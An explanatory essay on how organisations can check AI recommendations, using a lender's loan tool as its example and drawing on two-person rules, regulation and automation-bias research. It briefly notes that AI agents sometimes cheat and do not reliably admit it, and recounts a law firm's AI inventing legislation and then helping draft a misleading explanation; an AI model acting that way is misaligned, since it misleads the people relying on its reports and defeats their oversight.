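The US Defense Department's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present, each of whom knows the procedure well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step and stands where they could see one. Before joining a pair, a person goes through a reliability programme that checks their security background, medical history and competence at the job. The scrutiny continues afterwards, and a commander can suspend someone whose reliability comes into doubt. The two enter the restricted area together, and if one has to leave, the other can't stay alone. If either sees something wrong, they must stop it and report it.

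The two-person rule covers any work on the weapon, so rank gives no exemption. Even a general can't work alone, or serve as the second person without knowing the procedure. Offices often let a busy senior person approve work they don't understand, and let senior people's own work through without a check.

The nuclear rule covers the people who handle weapons and carry out orders, but not the US president, who can order a launch without anybody else's agreement. It would be odd to copy that exemption into an office, where the most senior people tend to make the most expensive decisions.

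Banks call their version *dual control*. Two employees each know half of the combination to a vault, so neither can open it alone. For a payment, one person enters the amount and the account, and a second person releases the money from a separate login. The software blocks one login from doing both, and larger payments often need someone more senior to release them. American bank supervisors also encourage banks to make staff take two consecutive weeks of leave each year, because many frauds need daily attention and are exposed when somebody else takes over the work. Staff hardly ever take offence at this rule, because it applies to everyone.

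Software firms usually make code review mandatory. An engineer proposes a change, automated tests run on it, and another engineer reads it, asks questions and approves it before it joins the shared code. Firms normally set their code-hosting software to block the change until it is approved, so nobody has to work up the courage to ask for a review. But on GitHub, a widely used hosting service, administrators can bypass the block unless the firm switches that option off. If the firm leaves it on, review is compulsory only for junior engineers, and senior ones can skip it.

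Dual control is mainly a defence against malice, while code review is mainly a way of finding mistakes. The difference matters when an organisation borrows from them. A second person makes theft harder just by being there, because the thief now needs an accomplice, but they can catch a mistake only if they look at the work itself and know enough to see what is wrong. Two honest people can easily share a misunderstanding. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon a few million dollars of interest, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, and all three misunderstood the same settings in the payment software.

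Errors in AI output are mostly of the second kind, so an approval button does little by itself. The checker at the lender has to open the accounts. (Whether a second checker catches much that the first one missed is a further question.)

Checking AI output still overlaps somewhat with guarding against malice, because AI agents sometimes cheat and don't reliably admit it. A checker should therefore get evidence from somewhere the tool doesn't control, for example by reading the accounts themselves rather than the tool's summary of them. A 2026 incident at Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, shows the risk. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), a junior associate there accepted a passage of legislation that the firm's AI program had invented, and the supervising partners didn't notice. When the High Court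 in London asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the same program had helped to produce. The firm had a sound two-person arrangement on paper, but apparently nobody had checked the passage against the statute.

### Which outputs to check

Checking everything is the simplest universal rule and often a wasteful one. A better rule compares the expected benefit of a check with its cost. Check when

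chance of a serious error × loss if it goes through × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

For the lending team, 2% of recommendations are seriously wrong, and a careful checker catches 60% of those. Suppose a check costs £15, counting the checker's time, the sender's time and the delay. If a bad loan would lose £20,000, a check is worth 0.02 × £20,000 × 0.6 = £240, so the lender should check every recommendation of that size. If a bad loan would lose at most £300, a check is worth at most £3.60, which is less than it costs, so the lender should check only a sample.

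The dividing line is the loss at which the two sides are equal, £15 / (0.02 × 0.6), or £1,250.

Suppose 200 of the 500 weekly recommendations could lose the lender £20,000 each and the other 300 could lose £300 each. Checking all 200 large ones costs £3,000 a week and catches 2.4 serious errors on average, which saves £48,000. Checking one in ten of the small ones costs £450 a week for 30 checks and saves about £108, a net loss of £342.

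That £342 helps the lender notice if the tool gets worse at small loans. At the usual error rate, the lender would find about five serious errors in small-loan recommendations over 13 weeks of sampling. If a software update made the tool much worse, so that about 8% of these recommendations were seriously wrong, the lender would find nearly 20 in the same sample. Without the sample, it would probably learn of the problem from its losses. Checking every small loan would start to pay for itself at roughly that 8% error rate.

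The formula deliberately leaves out the sender's seniority. It also doesn't adjust for how many errors each person lets through, although checking careless people more would in principle be more efficient. If it did, the lender would reveal its opinion of an employee every time it sent a check, which would bring back the 90%. The lender also doesn't know each person's error rate. The earlier arithmetic showed that a clean record over 50 of one sender's recommendations is close to worthless as evidence.

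Rules based on features of the output work better. Besides the possible loss, the lender can use the type of loan, whether the decision is hard to reverse, whether the tool has changed recently, and whether someone can open the original documents. A rule that every new employee has all their work checked for three months is also fine, provided everyone went through it, because colleagues can then infer only that the person is new, which they already know.

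The first number in the formula, the error rate, is the least reliable. Suppose a vendor assures the lender that its new tool makes a serious error only once in 1,000 recommendations. A check on a £20,000 loan would then be worth £12, less than the £15 it costs, so under the formula the lender would stop checking. If the true rate is still 2%, each skipped check saves £15 but loses £240 on average.

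The draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) asks banks to sort their models into risk tiers and use the tier to decide how intensively to validate each one. The tier depends on how much the model matters to the business and its customers, how complex it is and, for AI, how far people rely on its output and how much the model does on its own. The draft warns against letting one factor cancel another, so that a very important model doesn't end up in a low tier just because it is simple. The lender can apply the same principle by setting an amount above which somebody checks every recommendation, however good the tool's record seems.

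The finished rule can be short:

> Before we act on an AI recommendation that could lose us £1,250 or more, someone other than the sender compares its revenue, debt and security figures with the original documents. Below £1,250, software picks one recommendation in ten for the same check. The rule covers everyone who sends recommendations, including the head of lending. We check because the tool is seriously wrong about one time in 50.

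### When the law requires the check

A checker is better off pointing to a legal duty than to a company rule. Staff may speculate about why the manager chose a company rule, whereas the law is more like the minimum set from outside in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. However, few such duties apply to ordinary office work, and the clearest ones are narrow.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a two-person rule for AI. It concerns remote biometric identification, for example software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

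The duty will not apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then it won't apply to the lending team, because the Act requires two people only for biometric identification. Software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness also counts as high-risk, but it falls under a general requirement of human oversight.

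India moved faster in 2026, in banking and in the courts. The central bank published its draft guidance on 24 June (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI invites public comments on the draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles’*, 2026) and issued guidance on 3 December (EconoTimes, *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, 2026). The June draft covered nearly every kind of lender and defined a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that a bank uses to set the rate on a loan.

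The Reserve Bank of India's draft is mostly about validating models before and during use, rather than checking each recommendation. But where a bank can't fully explain how an AI model reaches its results, the Reserve Bank asked for ways to verify and corroborate the output before anyone uses it. It also asked that oversight take account of automation bias and tired decision-makers, and that overseers know enough to challenge, override or escalate the output.

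Under another provision in the draft, a bank should independently validate every model from an outside supplier, whatever certificates the supplier provides. This would make it somewhat less awkward to question a tool that a manager has bought, because a junior analyst who tests it would be following the bank's ordinary procedure rather than commenting on the manager's choice.

apurvap (2026), in *The rules you write for yourself*, a newsletter post, describes India as making verification a duty for banks and courts. For banks this is a little strong. The draft is written almost entirely in terms of what a bank "should" do, and where it conflicts with the central bank's binding directions, the directions win. An analyst could certainly cite it in an email, but it is guidance.

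The courts have gone further. In August 2024 a tribunal in Mumbai let a bank's insolvency case against a company go ahead, citing six earlier judgments. Three did not exist under the citations given. The other three were real cases, one of them misnamed, but they did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The appeal tribunal repeated the list in September 2025 without noticing the errors. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India set both decisions aside and sent the case back for rehearing. It declared that an advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct, and that a judge who relies on fake ones commits a serious lapse. It also told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee and work out the disciplinary consequences.

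The ruling gives junior lawyers in India a good excuse to ask a senior colleague, "Have you opened this judgment?" It concerns only precedents, and the court said that it had no bearing on the rightful use of AI.

The ruling binds judges as well as advocates, but the court was uneasy about making judges verify everything that advocates put before them. Courts trust lawyers about the cases they cite, and the court pointed to the hardship of verifying every one. Relying on the sender takes much less work than making every recipient start from scratch, but it would not have prevented this mistake. The bank stated on affidavit that its lawyers had never cited the six judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal seems to have trusted that tribunal's citations as it would a lawyer's. A rule that covered only advocates would have missed the tribunal's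 mistake, just as a code review that administrators can skip misses errors in their changes.

A document alone may also not be enough to change what people do. The Supreme Court's research centre had already published a white paper on AI and the judiciary in November 2025, calling for checks on AI-generated summaries and lists of precedents, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. The article also cites a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which had recorded more than 1,247 court cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations by early 2026. By late 2025, two or three new cases were appearing each day, compared with about two a week before that spring. Some of the increase probably reflects lawyers and judges looking harder for them.

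Outside banks and courts, most organisations have nothing similar to cite. apurvap notes that very little is being drafted for lower-stakes work, and asks why someone reviewing a sales forecast or a marketing text should be any less able to challenge it. The lending team, which lends in pounds, can't cite Indian guidance either. It has to rely on its own rule, which will carry more weight if it comes from the board than from the manager who will be doing the checking.

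### Objections to a universal rule

Experts complain that such rules waste their time, and sometimes they are right. If a check uses £60 of an expert's time instead of £15, the threshold for requiring a check rises from £1,250 to £5,000, and the rule should reflect that. Often the expert isn't needed, because a less experienced colleague can compare three figures with a set of accounts.

The complaint is weaker when experts want an exemption for the work they send. Suppose a senior loan officer filters the tool's recommendations so well that only 0.5% of those she forwards are seriously wrong, a quarter of the usual rate. If a checker catches 60% of those errors, checking one of her £20,000 loans is still worth £60 on average. The £15 check would stop being worthwhile only if her error rate fell below 0.125%, or one in 800. To be 95% confident that it was that low, the lender would need about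 4,000 checks of her work in a row without finding a serious error. Hardly anyone could build up that record, so in practice the lender would be granting the exemption on reputation.

A more interesting objection is that a universal rule takes away the compliment of being trusted. This is true, and the table shows how much the officer loses. When checks are optional and a manager leaves her work unchecked, her belief that the manager thinks poorly of her falls from 50% to 10%. Under a universal rule, she never gets that reassurance. Many of the agents in the control experiments plainly valued being left free, and were more generous as a result.

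But a manager can't compliment some people by leaving them unchecked without insulting the people who are checked, because being left alone is flattering only if the manager would have checked someone less trusted. In the example, half of the officers get the good news and half get the bad, and their average belief stays at 50% under every arrangement in the table. A manager can show confidence in someone without leaving bad loans unexamined, for example by giving her the hardest client or letting her present the case to the credit committee. The repeat experiments by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also suggest that an organisation will usually lose less in goodwill than it gains from control, at least when something real is at stake.

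The most serious objection to a compulsory check is that it turns into a ritual. Someone who has to check 200 recommendations a week, and finds a serious error in only two or three, can easily slide into ticking the box. This problem is hard to see because the check can still look worthwhile on average after losing most of its value. By the formula, a £15 check on a £20,000 loan pays for itself if it catches at least 3.75% of serious errors. At a 5% catch rate, the check is worth £20 instead of £240.

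An empty check can also be worse than none, because people later in the process relax when they see the tick. The appeal tribunal in the Indian case might well have looked harder at the six judgments if they hadn't come with another tribunal's authority behind them. The rule can help a little by asking for something that a person can't produce without opening the file. At the lender, the checker could have to enter the revenue figure from the accounts, and its page number, before the software releases the loan. That would prove that somebody found the page, but not that they thought about whether the loan was a good idea.

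## Getting the checker to judge before accepting the AI's answer

A checker who has opened the accounts may still approve a loan only because the AI tool recommended it, and removing the awkwardness of checking doesn't change that. Most participants in the experiments below had no colleague to offend and no manager who had chosen the tool, yet they often followed wrong advice.

### Errors of omission and commission

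Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. For example, the lender's tool might fail to flag a large debt that the applicant must repay in March, and the checker might overlook it too. A *commission error* happens when someone follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite that information. For example, the tool might recommend approval because it counted an insurance payout as sales, and the checker might accept the recommendation.

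A checker who compares each claim in the recommendation with the accounts may well notice the insurance payout. But this method won't uncover the debt, because the recommendation doesn't mention it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students worked through eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to track a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

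The aid stayed silent for 6 of the 100 events. In *Automation*, a report to NASA that covers the experiment, Skitka writes that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these (65%), and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

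The students expected the aid to make some mistakes. On average, they guessed that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, so an employer who looked only at the average would have been satisfied with it.

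Experienced people made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, and then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. So a lender needs a record made at the time of the check, and shouldn't rely on asking checkers afterwards whether they looked at the debt.

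*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains part of this through attention. It found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did for the students. A loan checker who answers email between files is in much the same position.

### When a language model is wrong

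Those early aids issued short alarms and instructions. A language model can give a fluent paragraph of reasons for its advice, which may make wrong advice harder to spot. Recent trials suggest that people still follow a good deal of this wrong advice.

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range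 of 8.3 to 19.7.

That average includes three cases in which neither group saw a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was roughly twice as large. Using the tool was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training clearly didn't make the physicians immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped a little.

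Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, either alone or with an assistant secretly set to give a wrong answer about half the time. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time. People with the assistant were also more confident than those working alone (77% compared with 65%).

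People with access to AI also become much less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose details that the model would nearly always get wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, those without AI declined 32% of the questions and got 28% right, while those who could ask the AI declined 2% and got 11% right.

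This matters because "I can't tell from these accounts" is often the most useful answer a checker can give. Someone then fetches the missing document instead of moving the loan forward on a confident guess.

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than the lending team's 2%. The results therefore show how people treat a wrong answer when they're given one, but the lender can't use them to estimate how many bad loans will get through.

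### Experts who ignore good advice

Checkers can also fail by rejecting correct recommendations. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. The physicians with access did not diagnose significantly better, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Those with access evidently missed much of what the model could offer, though some may have asked it poor questions rather than dismissed good answers.

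Such results are common. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies on the subject have found *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than a person. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The same article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

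Both failures can occur in the same people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. Participants rejected 28% of the correct recommendations and 39% of the wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to reject.

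At these rates, the lender's checkers would reject 28% of the team's 490 sound recommendations each week and 39% of its 10 seriously wrong ones. They would turn away about 136 good loans to stop four bad ones. People would presumably override a tool less often if it were right 98% of the time, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows why the lender can't judge a remedy by how often it makes people disagree with the tool. A good remedy makes them reject a larger share of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting many more of the sound ones.

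### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

People tend to treat an AI tool's explanation as a sign of competence, so having the tool explain itself may not help the checker spot flaws in its reasoning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle inaccurate AI answers. Explanations alone could make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Links to sources worked better, probably because they make checking quicker, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test.

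Other research supports this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer presentations of the advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they told good advice from bad.

The lender might still want explanations for other reasons, such as telling an applicant why it refused a loan. Explanations are easy to produce, and a checker who has already formed a view can use them to see where the AI disagrees, but reading them before forming a view is risky.

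### Answering before seeing the tool's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

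When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The three designs that made people pause raised this to 27%, and cut the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI at all got 49% of the same questions right. Forced thinking therefore recovered less than half of what the wrong suggestions had cost. (Every AI design included an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the explanations.)

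The forced designs did not improve accuracy across all the questions, which was about 56% with both kinds of design. Presumably people who caught more bad suggestions also rejected some good ones. A lender might accept that trade-off, because a bad loan usually costs much more than a good one earns. An organisation would gain nothing from it if accepting a bad suggestion and rejecting a good one were about equally harmful.

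Participants rated the forced designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked the tool most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between designs. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more than others. A later paper on AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

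The experiment was too small to show which of the three designs works best. Making people ask for the answer looks weakest, judging by two of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. With no money at stake, people got 11% of the film questions right when they had to request the AI's answer and 7% when it appeared automatically, both far below the 28% or so without AI. The case for answering first is somewhat better. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research on predicting loan defaults, in which people made better decisions if they saw the recommendation only after deciding for themselves. Answering first also leaves a record, unlike a 30-second wait.

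A drawback of judging first is that people may stick to an answer once they have written it down. Almog's freelancers kept their first answer in 36% of disagreements with a more accurate AI, even when their switching stayed private. So changing an answer must not require more justification than keeping it.

### Evidence first, and a first answer the tool never sees

Answering first only helps if the checker has evidence to base the answer on. At the lender, this means reading the accounts before the recommendation, which gives the checker a chance of finding the debt that the recommendation omits. Checking the recommendation line by line can't reveal that debt.

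In practice, colleagues forward recommendations by email, with the answer in the first sentence. By the time the checker opens the accounts, they already know what the tool recommended and usually what the colleague thinks. To prevent this, the lender would have to make senders submit files to a queue, with software that hides both the recommendation and the colleague's opinion until the checker has saved an answer. This would take some development work and slow decisions slightly.

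Checkers should keep their first answer out of the tool too, because it can steer the tool's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) scored whether a model adopted somebody else's suggested next step as part of its own plan. If a loan officer types "I'm inclined to decline this one, do you agree?", the tool may say yes only because the officer leaned that way. Likewise, a recommendation shouldn't count as a second opinion if the sender's prompt was full of enthusiasm for it.

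### Making people answer for accuracy

Telling people they are accountable seems to do little by itself. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for how they worked with the automation, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and it may be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

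Payment and immediate feedback had a larger effect. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a ticket in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become more selective rather than just more suspicious. Few of the other remedies achieved this. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

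The experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which of them caused the result. Pay seems to have little effect without much feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues offered 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded people before every question. The share of questions that AI users declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, while people without AI declined 41%.

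Offices have trouble giving this kind of feedback. A borrower may default two years after the check, or repay a loan that nobody should have approved. It is therefore fairer to hold checkers accountable for whether their decision fits the documents they had. A manager can assess this within a week, but has to spend time rereading a few files.

### Teaching people how the tool fails

General warnings are easy to add, but they mostly don't work. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions for half of the participants, and it made no difference. Training that told students they *must* verify every instruction made no significant difference either. Blanchard and colleagues report that the standard notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes did not affect whether medical students took its advice. Such labels also annoyed some of the Microsoft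 employees.

Students did improve when the training described the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. But they still missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because an omission gives them no instruction to doubt.

The most useful training is probably specific to the tool. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study covering three kinds of task, in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. A lender could keep a one-page list of its tool's real failures, such as "counts one-off income as revenue" and "misses debts listed only in the notes". The main drawback is that somebody has to collect the failures and revise the list after each software update, or checkers will look for mistakes the tool no longer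 makes.

### One loan on a five-field form

The form below illustrates how several of these remedies could be combined, though nobody has tested this combination. Suppose a bakery applies to borrow £60,000, and the tool recommends approval because revenue has grown three years running. The checker gets the application and the accounts, but not the recommendation.

| Field | What the checker enters |
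|---|---|
| 1. Revenue, debt and security, with page numbers | Revenue £380,000, £410,000, £455,000 and £480,000 (p. 4). Debts: £30,000 to a bank (p. 9) and £40,000 to a director, due in March (p. 11). Security: ovens and a van, £25,000 (p. 8). |
| 2. The likeliest reason this loan would fail | Last year's revenue includes a £45,000 insurance payout (p. 12). Without it, revenue fell to £435,000. |
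| 3. My answer (approve, decline or can't tell) and how sure I am | Decline, 70% sure. |
| *The software locks fields 1 to 3 and shows the recommendation* | |
| 4. Where the tool and I differ, and which page settles it | The tool counts the payout as revenue (p. 12). It doesn't mention the director's loan (p. 11). |
| 5. Final answer, and the evidence for it | Decline, unless the director agrees in writing to wait for the money. |

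The four revenue figures match the ones in the recommendation, so a check that only compared figures would have passed this loan. The first field required a list of debts from the accounts themselves, which revealed a director's loan that could use up two-thirds of the new money in March. The second field prompted the checker to ask where last year's growth came from.

The form should work equally well when the tool is right. Suppose another checker answers "decline, 60% sure" because she can find no security for a loan. The tool then points to a guarantee on page 14. She opens the page, finds that the guarantee is valid and changes her answer to "approve". Her manager should treat this as a successful check.

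Checkers give evidence in field 5 whatever their final answer is. If only those who overruled the tool had to cite a page, agreeing would be the quicker way to clear the queue. "Can't tell" also has to be an acceptable answer. A checker who chooses it names the missing document in field 4, and the loan is put on hold.

If the form takes six minutes, three more than comparing the figures alone, the lending rule's 230 checks a week would take 23 hours. At £1 a minute, the form would add £3 to each check. For a loan that could lose £20,000, the form would cover its extra cost if it raised the share of serious errors caught by 0.75 percentage points (£3 divided by 0.02 × £20,000). For a loan that could lose £1,250, it would have to raise that share by 12 points, which would be hard to achieve. The lender could reasonably keep the full form for the large loans and use only the figures and the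 first answer for the rest.

Rushing would waste much of this effort. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, regular users of the assistant solved 12% of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 20% when there was no time limit. A team that can't spare 23 hours would do better to raise the £1,250 threshold than to hurry its checkers through the form.

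## Adding a second checker without losing the first

Even a careful checker who fills in every field of the form will miss some bad loans, so the usual remedy is to add a second checker. In theory, if the first checker misses 40% of the seriously wrong recommendations, and the second is just as careful and makes unrelated misses, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% get past both. Together they catch 84%, or 8.4 of the lending team's 10 serious errors a week, compared with 6 for one checker.

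But each checker now knows that someone else shares the responsibility, and may make less effort as a result. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. Suppose both relax a little and catch only 40% of the errors each. Then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the errors get past both, and the pair catches 64%. The lender pays for twice as many checks and catches 0.4 more errors a week. If each checker's rate falls below about 37%, the pair catches fewer errors than one careful person.

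Two careful people can also have the same blind spots. Suppose 3 of the 10 errors can be found only in documents that neither checker opens. If the first checker catches 6 of the other 7, the second can find at most one more.

| Serious errors a week, out of 10 | Both careful, misses unrelated | Both relaxed, misses unrelated | Both careful, same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
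| Only the first catches it | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Only the second catches it | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Neither catches it | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Total caught | 8.4 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

A manager would naturally judge a second checker by counting the errors that only that checker caught, and so could easily overlook that both checkers have relaxed. That count is 2.4 a week in both of the first two columns, because when both relax, the first checker leaves more errors for the second to find.

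The totals also depend on one objection being enough to stop a loan. If it takes two, even the careful pair stops only the 3.6 errors that both checkers catch, fewer than one checker would stop alone.

### Pairs watching the same machine

For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin measured how much people relax. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, ordering chemicals, changing coolant and monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. Fully checking a diagnosis required clicking on two raw readings. Half of the participants did everything alone. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation shared the monitoring, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

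On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Pairs covered 125 between them, counting diagnoses that at least one partner checked, but their lead over people working alone could be due to chance. Two people who each checked 112 would have covered about 137 if their choices of what to check were unrelated. The pairs' lead came mostly from the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less.

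That experiment measured effort, not errors caught, because the automation never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures and varied the feedback people expected. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people working alone, and two of them together did better than one. For a checker at the lender, a 25% drop would mean catching 45% of errors instead of 60%, and a pair with unrelated misses would catch about 70%.

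Aviation researchers had already found little benefit from a second person. Skitka's student experiment with "Verify" prompts also compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the gauges and solved multiplication problems in between. Having a second student made no significant difference to errors of omission or commission.

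According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) studied professional aircrews and also found no obvious advantage for teams. Skitka's report mentions a companion simulation with pilots, apparently the same study, which had only two-person crews and no matching group of pilots flying alone. That design can show that crews still make automation errors, but not how many more a lone pilot would have made.

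### Checks made one after the other

In offices, the second check usually comes after the first. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in two experiments in 2022, which Cymek (2024) summarises in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while handling two other tasks. When the second person couldn't see the first person's decisions, neither reduced their effort. When the second person could see them, and the first appeared to be highly reliable, the second checked much less and missed more defects than someone working alone. The pairs still found more defects than people working alone in both experiments.

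In Cymek's two newer experiments, people had only one task. About 60 people took part in each, searching noisy images for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs, much as a radiologist searches a mammogram. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Two people working alone would have found about 65% between them, so there was no sign of loafing in the pairs.

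In the second of these experiments, the second inspectors could see marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but this wasn't significantly less than the 7.6 seconds soloists spent. For the last quarter of the images, Cymek removed the marks, as if the partner had become tired. The pairs found 67% of the targets in those images, about as many as the pairs in the other experiment, so hiding the first result made little difference here.

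Cymek suggests that people loaf more when other tasks compete for their attention, which would explain why the 2022 results were worse. Nobody has tested this directly, but a loan checker who also answers clients' emails is more like the 2022 participants.

The pairs' success is also limited evidence for adding a second checker. Pairs spent about twice as long on each image as soloists did, and the experiments had no group of soloists with twice the time, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time rather than the second person. Pairs also raised more false alarms than soloists. In the experiment with hidden results, they raised 3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for soloists. The partners never really worked together, because Cymek combined the results of strangers afterwards, whereas in an office the second checker may know that the first is usually right or is their boss.

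The first checker's apparent skill does seem to matter. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) expected second inspectors to relax if they heard that their predecessor was very experienced, but they did better. Cymek attributes this to the predecessor having found only 66% of the defects, which let the second inspectors see that their own work was necessary.

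The second checker's job is therefore hardest when the first checker is excellent, and some of the best first checkers are machines. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students following the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

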